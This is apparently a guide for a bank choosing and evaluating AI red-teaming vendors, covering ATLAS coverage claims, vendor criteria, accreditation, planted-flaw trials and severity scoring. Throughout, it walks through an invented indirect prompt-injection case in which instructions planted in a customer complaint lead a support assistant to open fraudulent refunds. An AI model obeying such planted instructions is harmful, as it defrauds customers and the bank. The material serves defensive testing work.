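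Reference documents also go out of date. In March 2026, a draft from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, stated that ATLAS had no tactics for Lateral Movement or Command and Control. Both already existed, since MITRE's file dates Lateral Movement to 27 October 2025 and Command and Control to 11 April 2024. The draft's totals match those of the September 2025 release, which lacked Lateral Movement but must have included Command and Control among its 15 tactics. The draft was therefore out of date on Lateral Movement and wrong about Command and Control even for that release. Anyone who used it to plan a test of the bank would have had no tactic for an attacker who moves from a notebook to the model registry.

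A vendor's coverage percentage also falls as the catalogue grows, even if its tests stay the same. Suppose a vendor tests 24 entries, all of which were in the September 2025 release of ATLAS. That release had 112 techniques and sub-techniques, so the vendor covered 21 per cent. The February 2026 release had 140, according to the guide *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), which lowers the share to 17 per cent. Release 2026.07 has 178, which lowers it to 13 per cent. A buyer who compared this year's 13 per cent with last year's 21 might think the vendor had cut its service.

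ATT&CK changes more slowly but causes the same problem. MITRE counted 222 techniques in its Enterprise section in April 2026, five fewer than in October. The split of Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment affects tactic counts more. A product with one rule under Defense Evasion could claim to cover that tactic, but the rule may fit only one of the two new ones. The product could then lose full tactic coverage even though it detects the same things as before.

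Vendors can handle this by giving the release number with every count and keeping old results under the old release. Tools also need to recognise old names. For example, promptfoo still accepts "ML attack staging" for the tactic now called AI Attack Staging. When a new release comes out, the bank's testers should list the new entries that apply to it as untested, so that if coverage falls, they can see which tests remain to be done.

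### What happened when vendors advertised ATT&CK coverage

Vendors have advertised ATT&CK coverage for longer than ATLAS coverage, and researchers have had time to examine the results. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), analysed the detection rules used by Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, three commercial products that monitor computers for signs of attack. The products' developers tag most rules with ATT&CK techniques. The researchers studied the rules as they stood in October 2022, when ATT&CK had 14 tactics and 191 techniques.

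The three products covered 13 or 14 of the 14 tactics but only 48 to 55 per cent of the techniques. Many of their rules were also ones that the developers themselves considered low priority. Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score, so Virkud and colleagues repeated the count with high-risk rules only:

| Product | Tactics, all rules | Techniques, all rules | Tactics, high-risk rules | Techniques, high-risk rules |
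|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk | 14 of 14 | 52% | 13 of 14 | 25% |
| Elastic | 13 of 14 | 48% | 12 of 14 | 26% |

Technique coverage fell by about half, while each product lost coverage of only one tactic. This is strong evidence against measuring coverage by tactics, because a product can lose much of its protection while its tactic count barely changes.

For 53 of the techniques, none of the three products had a rule. The researchers read MITRE's descriptions and found a plausible reason for the gap in 51 cases. In 21 of them, the available detection methods would work badly, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Others involve activity that software on a company's computers can't detect, such as an attacker studying the company's social media. A vendor that insisted on full coverage would have to write poor rules for such techniques. Vendors may be similarly tempted to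 invent weak checks so they can claim coverage of ATLAS entries that have nothing to test.

Virkud and colleagues also compared labels. At least two of the products had rules for the same 37 threats, such as particular malware or hacking groups. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a single ATT&CK label, and the labels agreed perfectly for only one. Some disagreement is natural, because one piece of malware does many things and two products may detect different parts of its behaviour. But some nearly identical rules also had different labels. Elastic and Splunk both have rules that detect suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labels the activity as Command and Control, which means that the attacker is controlling the computer, while Splunk labels it as Exfiltration, which means that the attacker is stealing data.

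The percentages are out of date, because the rules are four years old and ATT&CK has grown since. The study also covers products that detect attacks, whereas penetration testers carry them out. Its findings on labelling probably apply to ATLAS testing better than its percentages do, because ATLAS entries overlap in much the same way and testers also choose labels by judgement. So two vendors that each claim the same 24 entries may have run quite different attacks.

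The study also found 19 security vendors that had used ATT&CK in advertisements. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that customers took 90 per cent coverage to mean "90% secure". MITRE's guidance warned against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, and its staff told the researchers to look at the details of each detection instead of the coverage score. More recent MITRE work, summarised in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, supports that advice. In case studies of 144 Windows detection rules and of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, high technique coverage could hide gaps in implementation coverage.

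### Where a mapping helps

ATLAS labels still help the bank compare findings and follow up on them. If one vendor writes "context hijacking" and another writes "document-borne prompt attack", the bank can't easily tell whether they found the same problem. If both reports use AML.T0051.001, the bank can look up a common definition, find the mitigations that MITRE links to the entry and ask next year's testers to try the same kind of attack. The labels don't have to be perfectly consistent for this. One MITRE employee told Virkud and colleagues that varied labels for the same threat could even be good, and the researchers agreed that experienced analysts would have little trouble with them. But the total number of labels doesn't measure security.

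A mapping also shows what was not tested. From the list of applicable entries, the bank can see 16 that nobody tested, which a record of the testers' work alone would not show. It can then decide whether to pay for more work. Even a manager who knows nothing about model extraction can see that its line is blank and ask why.

However, the percentage gives every entry equal weight. The refund attack could cost the bank far more than several other entries combined, yet a test that skipped it could still reach 60 per cent. ATLAS also can't list attacks that nobody has reported, or faults specific to one client's code, such as a refund tool that accepts a stranger's account as the payee. Its entry for tool misuse would lead a good tester towards that fault, but a poor tester could cover the entry without finding it. Testers therefore do better to choose attacks by their likely impact, as the bank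 did in its scope, and calculate the coverage afterwards.

### Wording a claim that others can check

A vendor's advertisement describes what its service could test, while a report describes what the testers did for one client. If the vendor gives a single coverage figure for both, a buyer may assume that the testers covered everything advertised for that client. The vendor should therefore state separately what it can test and what it tested for that client.

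For the service, the vendor could write: "We have test procedures for 70 of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS release 2026.07. The attached list shows the access each procedure needs." A buyer can compare this list with its own systems before signing a contract.

For the bank's report, the claim could read:

> In November 2026, we tested 24 of the 40 entries in ATLAS release 2026.07 that apply to the bank's support assistant and fraud classifier. We ran separate attacks for 20 of them. The other four describe attacks that we also counted under another entry. Annex A gives the variants, attempts, access and results for each entry. Annex B lists the 16 applicable entries that we did not test and the 138 that we judged not to apply, with our reasons.

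Annex A can show how thoroughly each technique was tested. Its line for Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) might read: "Case notes: five wordings, ten attempts each, as an outside user, resulting in 10 fraudulent refund tickets. Help articles: five wordings, ten attempts each, as an insider, resulting in 6 fraudulent tickets. Account records: not tested." The entry for account records matters most to the bank's engineers, because a customer may be able to type instructions into an account's name or address field.

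A vendor can honestly claim "full coverage" if it defines the term in the same way. If the testers had tried all 40 applicable entries, they could have claimed to cover every entry they judged applicable in release 2026.07, and attached the same two annexes. The bank could then dispute any of the 138 exclusions, or decide that one wording and three attempts were too few for an entry it cares about.

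## How a buyer can check a testing vendor

The bank has to choose a vendor before the test, but the records that support a claim about coverage or false positives exist only afterward. To make the choice, it has sales material, a sample report, perhaps a certificate, and the vendor's answers to its questions. Checking these takes a few days of staff time. A trial on a copy of the bank's own system costs far more but gives much stronger evidence, so the bank can use the documents to narrow its list to one or two vendors and then run the trial.

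### OWASP's criteria for vendors

In February 2026, OWASP published a guide for organisations that are choosing a red-teaming service or an automated tool, OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, its intended readers are security chiefs, security architects, governance teams and procurement staff. The guide has separate criteria for simple and advanced systems:

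| | Simple systems | Advanced systems |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Chatbots, internal assistants, retrieval from company documents | Agents that call tools, groups of agents that work together |
| What the vendor should be able to test | Long conversations, manipulation through an assumed persona, attacks on retrieval, repeated attempts | Altered tool inputs, instructions planted in memory, attacks that spread between agents, ordinary users who reach administrators' tools |
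| Examples of metrics | Jailbreak success rate, guardrail bypass rate, frequency of false statements, severity of leaks | Rate of unsafe tool calls, frequency of tool misfires, rate of contamination between agents |

The advanced class also includes systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. For these, the vendor should check whether the tool registry exposes abilities that the agent doesn't need.

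Good signs in a vendor include reproducible multi-turn tests, custom attacks that lead to new findings, human review of severe findings, and reports that link each technical failure to its effect on the business. A buyer should be wary if the vendor passes off a stock library of jailbreaks as its own work, promises one-click testing or complete coverage, or examines the model's text but not what its tools do. OWASP also warns against severity scores that the vendor can't explain.

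A buyer still needs judgement to apply these criteria. The bank's assistant looks like a simple chatbot that retrieves documents, but its refund tool makes it an advanced system. A buyer who treated it as simple would skip the questions most relevant to the refund attack. The German testing firm usd raises this objection in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), noting that even a supposedly simple chatbot may connect to internal systems or trigger actions.

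usd also thinks that the guide gives automated tools too much prominence and neglects the web pages, apps and servers around the model. The firm sells tests by human experts that cover the whole system, so both complaints suit its business. The second is convincing anyway, because Microsoft's testers found an old and serious flaw in exactly that kind of surrounding software.

A jailbreak success rate depends on the target as much as on the tester, so a vendor that reports 60 per cent on one client's chatbot may be less skilled than one that reports 10 per cent on another's. The bank can learn more by asking each vendor to explain a past attack on an agent with tools step by step, using logs with the client's details removed. It can also ask for a few of the vendor's prompts and compare them with the public ones in garak.

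Help Net Security adds that vendors should keep logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack. The model may respond differently in the replay, but the bank's engineers can still see every message and tool call in order in the log. Buyers should also ask how long the vendor keeps their data, who can read it, and whether any of it goes to an outside model provider. This data includes the vendor's list of attacks that worked, which might be the most sensitive part for the bank.

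After choosing a vendor, the bank can put some of these expectations in the contract. OWASP AI Exchange recommends setting minimum coverage in advance for each layer of an agent: its reasoning, its tools, the infrastructure and the messages between agents. It also treats a gap in coverage as a finding, so a contract that included this rule would require the vendor to report whatever it didn't test.

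### Accreditation and standards in late 2026

CREST, a not-for-profit body that accredits security testing firms, launched two AI accreditations in 2026 that buyers could easily confuse. AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, which Simpson (2026) announced for CREST on 28 July, covers how a firm uses AI in its own testing. Security Testing of AI, launched on 25 August, covers whether a firm can test clients' AI systems.

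Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names ten firms that hold the July accreditation. These firms have shown CREST that they use AI responsibly, but that gives the bank no evidence that they can attack an agent. A vendor that advertises "CREST AI accreditation" should therefore name the standard.

The August accreditation is much closer to what the bank needs. CREST assesses a firm's expertise, staff competence, methods, quality controls, tools and the evidence behind its conclusions (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). The scope extends beyond the model to prompts, retrieval, memory, tools and any other system that the model's output affects. Non-members can apply too, but every applicant must already hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time (Compare the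 Cloud, *Testing the testers*).

However, the accreditation covers tests of generative AI and language-model systems, so it is weak evidence that a firm can test the bank's fraud classifier. It also applies to the firm, but the quality of a test depends heavily on the two or three people who carry it out. CREST developed the standard with the testing industry, whose members know the work well but have an interest in a standard they can meet.

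No international standard for AI red teaming is finished yet, so a vendor cannot meet one. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are writing a series on testing AI called ISO/IEC 42119, and Part 7 will cover red teaming. ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, from Serbia's standards institute, describes the scope of Part 7 as guidance on planning, carrying out and reporting such tests for all types of AI system. The project began in April 2025, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, still listed it as a work item in August 2026. Because Part 7 is guidance, even the final text may not give an assessor clear grounds to pass or fail a vendor.

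Other parts of the series are at different stages:

- Part 2 applies existing software-testing standards to AI. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) gives its publication date as 2 November 2025.
- Part 3, on verification and validation, had reached a final draft according to ANSI's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
- Part 8 covers systems that generate text from prompts and includes red teaming among its methods. Singapore proposed it, as SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports, and ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* lists it as under development.

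A vendor's claim to follow Part 2 could be true, but it would show only a general approach to testing. Some vendors may instead show a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't measure the organisation's skill at breaking into AI systems.

HackerOne, which sells security tests of AI systems, describes the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. According to HackerOne, the standard requires those who build and run AI systems to test the systems' security before release and again before deployment, and encourages them to use independent testers with relevant expertise. A buyer could cite the standard as a reason to commission a test, but not as proof that a particular vendor is competent.

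National bodies have so far done more to encourage a market for AI assurance than to certify testers. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) examines the market's problems and possible ways to support its quality. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, has published guidance for the organisations it accredits, but the guidance concerns their own use of AI tools and adds no new requirements. Buyers may also have to wait for a qualification for individual testers. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reports that ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, hopes to begin trials of an AI security exam in early 2027.

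### Who owns the tester, and what else it sells

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo. It plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents, and to continue the open-source project. The acquisition was subject to closing conditions, so a buyer of testing services should confirm who owns Promptfoo when signing a contract.

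If the bank's assistant runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would own both the model and promptfoo, the tool that tests it. That could create pressure to test the model less strictly, or to delay adding an attack that works especially well against it. If the assistant runs on a competitor's model, the bank should ask whether OpenAI could see the results, since they might reveal a rival's weaknesses. These concerns are worth raising, but they aren't evidence that promptfoo's results are biased. Anyone can read the tests in the open-source version and compare a new release with an old one.

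Avoiding every such connection would be difficult because Microsoft and NVIDIA, which make PyRIT and garak, also develop AI models. The bank can reduce the risk by choosing the attack goals itself and grading the attacks with its own records, since a new row in the refund database is equally good evidence whoever owns the tool that caused it.

Vendors that sell both the test and the fix have a more immediate conflict of interest. CrowdStrike's *AI Red Team Services*, for example, offers exercises in which one team attacks and another defends, and promotes the company's Charlotte AI as a way to improve detection. Such a test can be useful to a client that already owns the product and wants to know how well it works. But the vendor has a reason to exaggerate flaws its product can protect against and to pay less attention to the rest.

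A vendor that sells prompt filters might recommend that the bank use one to stop the refund attack. A filter could block some of the planted instructions, but the check on the server would still be missing. The bank's engineers could add that check themselves, and the vendor would earn nothing from it.

The contract can limit this conflict. For each finding, the vendor should describe the cause and at least one fix that doesn't require its own products, and it should disclose any commission it receives for recommending another company's products. If the bank buys the vendor's filter, another firm or the bank's own staff should do the retest, because the vendor would be under pressure to show that the money was well spent.

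### A trial with planted flaws

To measure a vendor's skill directly, the bank can build a copy of its system, plant weaknesses in it, and count how many the vendor finds without help. All the results in this example are invented.

The most realistic flaws to plant are ones that the bank has had before. Its engineers can undo old fixes, for instance by removing the rule that restricts refunds to the customer's own account. But a vendor that originally reported those flaws would have an unfair advantage. The bank could also create new flaws by switching off individual controls from OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, a list of testable controls that isn't tied to particular products. A few flaws should appear only in unusual conditions, such as when a tool returns an error or a conversation grows too long for the model to process in full.

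Before the trial, someone at the bank has to exploit every planted flaw. Otherwise the bank might blame the vendor for missing a flaw that never worked. For attacks that depend on the model's response, that person should also record how often each one succeeds, because a vendor can reasonably miss an attack that works once in 50 attempts.

The vendor should get the same time, access and fee as in a normal test. It shouldn't know how many flaws there are, and preferably not that the bank planted any, because it might then send its best people. The bank can truthfully describe the work as a test on a copy, as most tests are. File and account names must not reveal the flaws.

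The bank also needs a rule, written in advance, for matching findings to flaws, because one finding may describe two flaws and two findings may describe the same one. A vendor may notice that refunds go to the wrong account but blame the model when the fault is in the server. The bank could count this as a hit if it wants to know whether the vendor notices problems, or as a miss if its engineers will rely on the vendor's explanation.

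The bank plants 20 flaws, and the vendor finds 15:

| Part of the copy | Example of a planted flaw | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund and lookup tools | The server accepts a stranger's account as the payee | 5 | 5 |
| Document store | The store indexes complaints without any review | 4 | 3 |
| Chat page | The page loads images from any web address | 3 | 3 |
| Passwords and keys | A help article contains a working key | 3 | 3 |
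| Model registry | The server loads model files that contain code | 3 | 1 |
| Training data | A read-only account can change fraud labels | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 15 |

The detection rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of about 53 to 89 per cent, so the vendor might miss anywhere from one in nine such flaws to about half. The individual rows are more useful because they show that the vendor found 14 of the 15 flaws around the assistant but only one of the five in the model pipeline. The bank might therefore hire it for the assistant and find another vendor for the fraud classifier. The overall rate also depends on the mix of flaws. If the bank had planted ten in each area and the vendor's detection rate in each had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 57 per cent.

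The vendor's report contains 21 findings, and six of them match no planted flaw. The bank shouldn't assume these six are false, because the copy also has whatever unknown weaknesses the live system has. The bank's engineers reproduce four of them, which they now need to fix in the live system too, and conclude that the other two are wrong. The false-discovery share is therefore 2 of 21, or about 10 per cent. Counting all six as false would have given 29 per cent and penalised the vendor for its four most valuable findings.

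The four real flaws the vendor found also give a rough estimate of how many remain. If the vendor finds 75 per cent of real flaws, the same rate as for planted ones, there were about five in total, so one or two may remain. This assumes that real flaws are no harder to find than planted ones, which is optimistic, because the bank's own staff and earlier testers had already missed the real ones.

The bank can test for false findings more deliberately by adding decoys, such as a password that looks real but opens nothing, or a system prompt that the assistant readily reveals but that contains nothing useful. A careful vendor would try the password before reporting it as a serious leak.

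If the bank tries two vendors on identical copies, it should compare which flaws each one found. Suppose the first vendor finds 15 of the 20 flaws and the second finds 11, including nine that the first also found. The first vendor alone found six flaws, and the second alone found two. Two equally skilled vendors would produce a split at least this uneven about 29 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the first is better.

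### What the trial cannot show

People can plant only the flaws they have thought of, so a vendor that finds every one may still be unable to invent an attack. That ability is probably the main reason to pay for human experts, and the four unexpected findings are better evidence of it than the 15 hits.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. Each of the bank's 20 has a single cause, while a real attack may depend on three harmless-looking settings in different parts of the system. The bank could plant a few flaws that combine settings in this way, but they take longer to build and check, and they still reflect only what the bank considers difficult.

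The result applies to the people and tools the vendor used at the time. If the vendor sends different testers to the real job or changes the model behind its attack program, the 75 per cent may no longer hold. The contract can name the testers, but the bank would need to plant some new flaws to check the vendor again after a major change of tools.

### Using two independent testers

A bank that can't afford to build a trial can compare the reports of two vendors that tested the same system separately. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws, the second finds ten, and six appear in both reports. Together they have found 16. The second vendor found six of the first vendor's 12, so it seems to find about half of all flaws. If its ten findings are half of the total, there are 20 flaws:

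estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Four flaws therefore remain unfound. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many animals in a later catch are marked.

With so few findings, the estimate is rough. If the reports had shared five flaws instead of six, the estimated total would have been 24, with seven unfound. If they had shared seven, it would have been about 17, with two unfound. Even if the system contained 30 flaws, and one vendor found 12 of them at random and the other found ten, their reports would share at least six about 12 per cent of the time.

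The method also assumes that both vendors test the same version of the system, that all their findings are real, that the bank matches the findings correctly, and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Most importantly, it assumes that the two vendors find flaws independently, so a flaw the first found is no more likely than any other to appear in the second's report.

If the vendors use the same tools, this last assumption fails and the estimate is too low. Suppose the system has 30 flaws, and both vendors rely on a scanner that can detect only 15 of them. The first vendor finds 12, the second finds ten, and eight of these are the same. The formula gives a total of 15, and the vendors have found 14 between them, so the bank would expect one more flaw when 16 remain. CSET's *AI red teaming design* warns that a team's tools limit what it can discover and can create a false sense of security.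 A second team with the same tools may only strengthen that false sense of security. The estimate is also too low when the vendors use different tools but both find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

Other problems make the estimate too high. If one vendor concentrates on the tools and the other on the document store, they will share few findings and the formula will predict many more flaws than exist. The estimate will also be too high if the bank fails to recognise the same flaw in both reports. The bank should match findings by faulty component and cause, because two vendors may give one flaw different ATLAS identifiers. False findings also inflate the estimate. If two of the findings reported only by the first vendor are false, removing them lowers the estimate from 20 to about 17.

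To get a useful estimate, the bank should give both vendors the same scope and access, run the tests at the same time on separate copies of the system, and stop the vendors from sharing notes. It should choose vendors that work differently, such as one that relies on automated attacks and one that tests mostly by hand. Since two full tests are expensive, the bank could limit the second to the refund tool and document store, and calculate the estimate from both vendors' findings in only those two areas.

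## Reporting to engineers and to executives

The bank's engineers need enough detail to reproduce the refund attack and fix its cause. The executives have to decide how quickly to fix it and how much disruption to accept in the meantime. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) from AISI Japan, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, recommends a separate report for each purpose. The testers write a results report. The people who run the system check it for factual errors, then write a final report that covers the effect on the business, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it could do.

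This division makes sense because an outside tester can show that the assistant opens a fraudulent ticket but may not know how carefully the bank's staff check refunds. But it also means the managers responsible for the assistant describe its flaws to their own superiors. The testers should therefore check the final report against their results before the executives read it.

### The engineer's entry

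The testers might record the refund attack as follows. The whole example is invented, including the build numbers, dates, costs and refund limit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | One customer's complaint can make the assistant request a refund from another customer's account |
| Affected parts | Refund server, build 4.12; document store; assistant with system prompt 31 and the provider's model version of 2 November 2026 |
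| Access assumed | An ordinary customer account |
| ATLAS release 2026.07 | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001); AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) |
| Steps | As customer A, submit a complaint that contains a test instruction. Wait for the document store to index the case note. As customer B, ask a question about refunds. Search the ticket database for a pending refund from B's account to A's. |
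| Result | 10 successes in 50 attempts on a copy of the system, using five wordings ten times each. The store returned the note in 40 attempts. |
| Grader and confirmation | A database rule flagged 12 tickets. A tester checked them against the tool's log and discarded two left over from earlier attempts. A second tester reproduced the attack on a fresh copy. |
| Consequence | A pending refund of up to £500 per ticket. An employee has to approve it. We did not test whether the employee would notice the wrong payee. |
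| Root cause | The server accepts any payee. It accepted the same request when we sent it directly from B's session, without the model. |
| Signs of past use | None in the live refund tickets since the assistant's launch |
| Fix and owner | Allow refunds only to the customer's own account. Payments engineering, about three days. |
| Retest | Repeat the direct request and the 50 attempts, add wordings that the engineers have not seen, and check that genuine refunds still work |
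| Logs | Attempts 1 to 50, in the restricted evidence store |

The OWASP AI Exchange asks for each finding to include the steps to reproduce it and the observed reproduction rate, because a single pass or fail result can't describe a model whose behaviour varies. Without the rate, an engineer who followed the steps once would probably see nothing wrong and might close the ticket.

The entry needs a root cause as well as the ATLAS identifiers, because engineers can't work out what to fix from the identifiers alone. The model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions needs a different fix, so it goes in a separate entry.

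AISI Japan suggests using the testing tool's own records as logs. When people type the attacks by hand, a proxy (a program between the tester and the target) can record everything they send. AISI Japan also asks for a screenshot of each successful attack. At the bank, the ticket and the tool's log are stronger evidence than a screenshot.

Some findings can't wait for the report. AISI Japan advises the testers and the client to agree in advance how to report a critical flaw immediately. For example, if the live refund server runs the same build as the copy, the testers should phone the bank that day.

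### Restricting live attack material

The entry describes the test instruction without quoting it. Attackers could use the five wordings against the bank until it fixes the server, and the wordings may keep working against other companies that use the same model. The report may also contain working passwords, internal addresses or customer data from the logs. The bank should keep all of this in a separate annex with its own access list. The engineer who adds the server rule doesn't need the wordings, but whoever carries out the retest does.

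If someone opens the report in an AI tool, the model may follow the attack text in it. If an employee saved the full report to a shared folder that the assistant's document store indexes, the test instruction could end up in a real customer's session. An executive who asked an AI assistant to summarise the report could trigger the same kind of attack. The annex belongs somewhere that no AI system reads by default, and the testers can replace the account details in each instruction with placeholders.

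Many security teams mark documents with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share them. TLP:RED restricts a document to named recipients, while TLP:AMBER lets recipients share it with people in their organisation and its clients who need it. A label can't stop someone from sharing a document, so the annex also needs access controls and a deletion date. AISI Japan likewise asks organisations to protect test records under their rules for confidential information and keep them for a set period.

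### What CVSS captures and misses

Engineers often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which software flaws to fix first. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. As *Narratives Mislead* (2026) explains, the assessor chooses a value for each of several metrics, such as whether the attacker needs an account. Each value has a fixed weight, and a formula turns the weights into a base score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical. Assessors who choose the same values get the same score, but changing one value can move a flaw to a different severity level.

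The refund attack shows how easily this can happen. Under CVSS version 3.1, the attacker works over the network, has an ordinary account and needs another user to do something. The attack doesn't reveal confidential data or stop the service. The two metrics open to argument are attack complexity, which is low if an attacker can expect repeatable success, and integrity impact, which measures how seriously the attacker can alter data.

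| | Limited effect on integrity | High effect on integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Low attack complexity | 3.5 (Low) | 5.7 (Medium) |
| High attack complexity | 2.6 (Low) | 4.8 (Medium) |

The effect of a single fraudulent ticket looks limited, but the ability to open hundreds might justify the higher value. The report should give the value of every metric as well as the score, so that the bank can see which judgement it disagrees with.

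CVSS has only two values for attack complexity, so it can't distinguish an attack that works 2 per cent of the time from one that works 20 per cent. If the provider updated its model and the success rate tripled, the score might not change. The base score also leaves out how much money the bank could lose and how many customers the attack could reach, because it measures a flaw's intrinsic severity.

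*SkillVetBench* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on "skills" for AI agents, shows how low such scores can be. Under CVSS version 4.0, skills with prompt-injection flaws averaged 3.57, and those that exposed data averaged 1.84. An LLM judge still classed the data-exposure skills as suspicious because their instructions could lead an agent to send data out. The judge may have been wrong about some of them, so the study is better evidence that the two methods disagree than that CVSS scores these flaws too low.

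*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) estimates the risk of prompt injection in a medical assistant from the scores of known flaws in vulnerability databases. This is reasonable for comparing designs before anyone has tested the system. It would be a poor basis for the bank's report, because a flaw in another product is weak evidence of the risk from a refund server that accepts any payee.

If testers use a language model to choose the values, a person should check each one against the evidence. *Narratives Mislead* tested models on a benchmark of 240 bug reports whose scores the affected vendors had confirmed. The models tended to err in particular directions, so their errors won't necessarily cancel out over a long report.

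### What OWASP's score for agents adds

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The reasoning is that an agent with tools and memory can turn a modest flaw into a much larger problem. Assessors rate ten characteristics as 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
- the reach of its tools
- control through ordinary language
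- use of information about its surroundings
- variation in its behaviour
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- memory
- changes of identity
- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

The bank's assistant would get 1 for control through language, because customers' words lead directly to tool calls. It would get 0.5 for memory, which lasts only for one conversation, and 0 for work with other agents. Two careful assessors could disagree about its autonomy score. The rubric gives 0 if a human is always involved and 0.5 if the agent acts alone only on non-critical tasks, and the assistant opens tickets alone but an employee approves the payments.

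These ratings describe the agent rather than the individual flaw, so an attack that opens a fraudulent refund would get the same ten ratings as one that makes the assistant swear. Only the rest of the score could distinguish them. The rating for variable behaviour also doesn't record how often a particular attack works. Assessors can use AIVSS as a reminder to consider tools, memory and autonomy, but the report still needs to state how many times each attack was tried and how many times it succeeded.

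AIVSS is also unfinished. Huang (2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to the security vendor Spektion, AIVSS was still at that version in mid-2026, and CVSS remained the main way to rate published software flaws. If the bank wants an AIVSS score, the report should give the version and show the CVSS score separately.

### Likelihood and consequence

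A single severity score hides whether a problem is likely, damaging or both. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM-based systems, scored attacks with CVSS and with OWASP's older Risk Rating method, which rates likelihood and impact separately. One attack scored 5.8 on each, for an overall score of 33.1 and a Medium rating. Another scored 4.8 for likelihood and 6.8 for impact. Its overall score was slightly lower, at 32.1, but it was rated High because the method treats an impact of 6 or more as high. An executive who saw only the overall scores would probably fix the less damaging problem first.

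An attack's success rate is only part of its likelihood. The refund attack works in 20 per cent of attempts, but a criminal also needs a motive and a way to plant the instruction. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to assume that attackers already know the techniques. For indirect injection, it bases the likelihood on whether an attacker can get text into the system unnoticed. Any of the bank's customers can do this by submitting a complaint, and the reward is money, so the likelihood is high even though most attempts fail.

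OWASP AI Exchange suggests rating the consequence by how far an agent can act alone, whether the attack persists across sessions, whether it can spread between agents, and whether anyone can reverse the damage. The planted case note stays in the document store and could affect many customers until someone deletes it. The bank has only one agent, so the attack can't spread to others. Staff can cancel a pending ticket, but recovering money from a criminal's account is much harder. The bank might call the consequence moderate for one ticket and serious if staff routinely approve refunds without checking the payee.

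The same guidance warns against dismissing a rare outcome with a high impact. If a different attack emptied an account once in 500 attempts, an average score could rank it below the refund attack. If the report shows the likelihood and impact ratings side by side, an executive can see that the attack is unlikely to succeed on any one attempt but potentially disastrous.

### The executive's version

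An executive report should begin with the decision the bank needs to make. It then explains what an attacker could do to the business, how sure the testers are, what they didn't test, what the fix costs and who is responsible for it. The refund finding might read:

> We ask the chief operating officer to approve switching off the support assistant's refund tool until we fix a flaw in our refund server. A criminal with an ordinary account could hide instructions in a complaint and make the assistant request a refund from another customer's account to the criminal's. This worked in 10 of 50 attempts on a copy of our system, and a criminal could keep trying. Each request could be for up to £500 and would need an employee's approval, but we have not tested whether employees would notice the wrong account. We found no sign in our live records that anyone has done this. We are confident that the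 flaw is real, because a second tester reproduced it, but less sure how often the attack would work on the live system. Payments engineering owns the fix and expects it to take about three days.

Every fact about the flaw in the executive paragraph also appears in the engineer's entry. The paragraph leaves out the ATLAS identifiers, the 12 flags and the model version because none of them would change the decision. It keeps the uncertainty about the employee's check because an executive could otherwise assume that human approval makes the attack harmless. It gives no total for the possible loss because nobody has measured how many fraudulent tickets staff would approve. An invented total would damage the testers' credibility once someone asked how they had calculated it, even if a large one might win approval faster.

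According to NeuralTrust, OWASP's draft red teaming manual also says testers should communicate results clearly to executives, engineers and compliance staff. The manual's landing page emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes, and NeuralTrust says the draft covers attack success rate, recall (sensitivity), false-positive rate and pass@k (success within *k* attempts). Those measures belong in the technical report, but an executive can understand "10 of 50 attempts" without knowing these terms.

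Software can produce some of this material. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes two exports from the company's scanner. Practitioners get a spreadsheet of every attempt, and executives get a PDF that summarises the scan's configuration, the main risks and their implications. The bank would still have to add the decision, the cost and the owner, which depend on its own staff and budget.

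### Heatmaps, single rates and clean results

The bank can give executives a short list of consequences and put the heatmap of ATLAS techniques in an annex. The heatmap fits on one page, but green might mean that the testers tried a technique, that no attempt succeeded, or that the technique doesn't apply. The boxes are also all the same size, so they don't show how much damage each technique could do.

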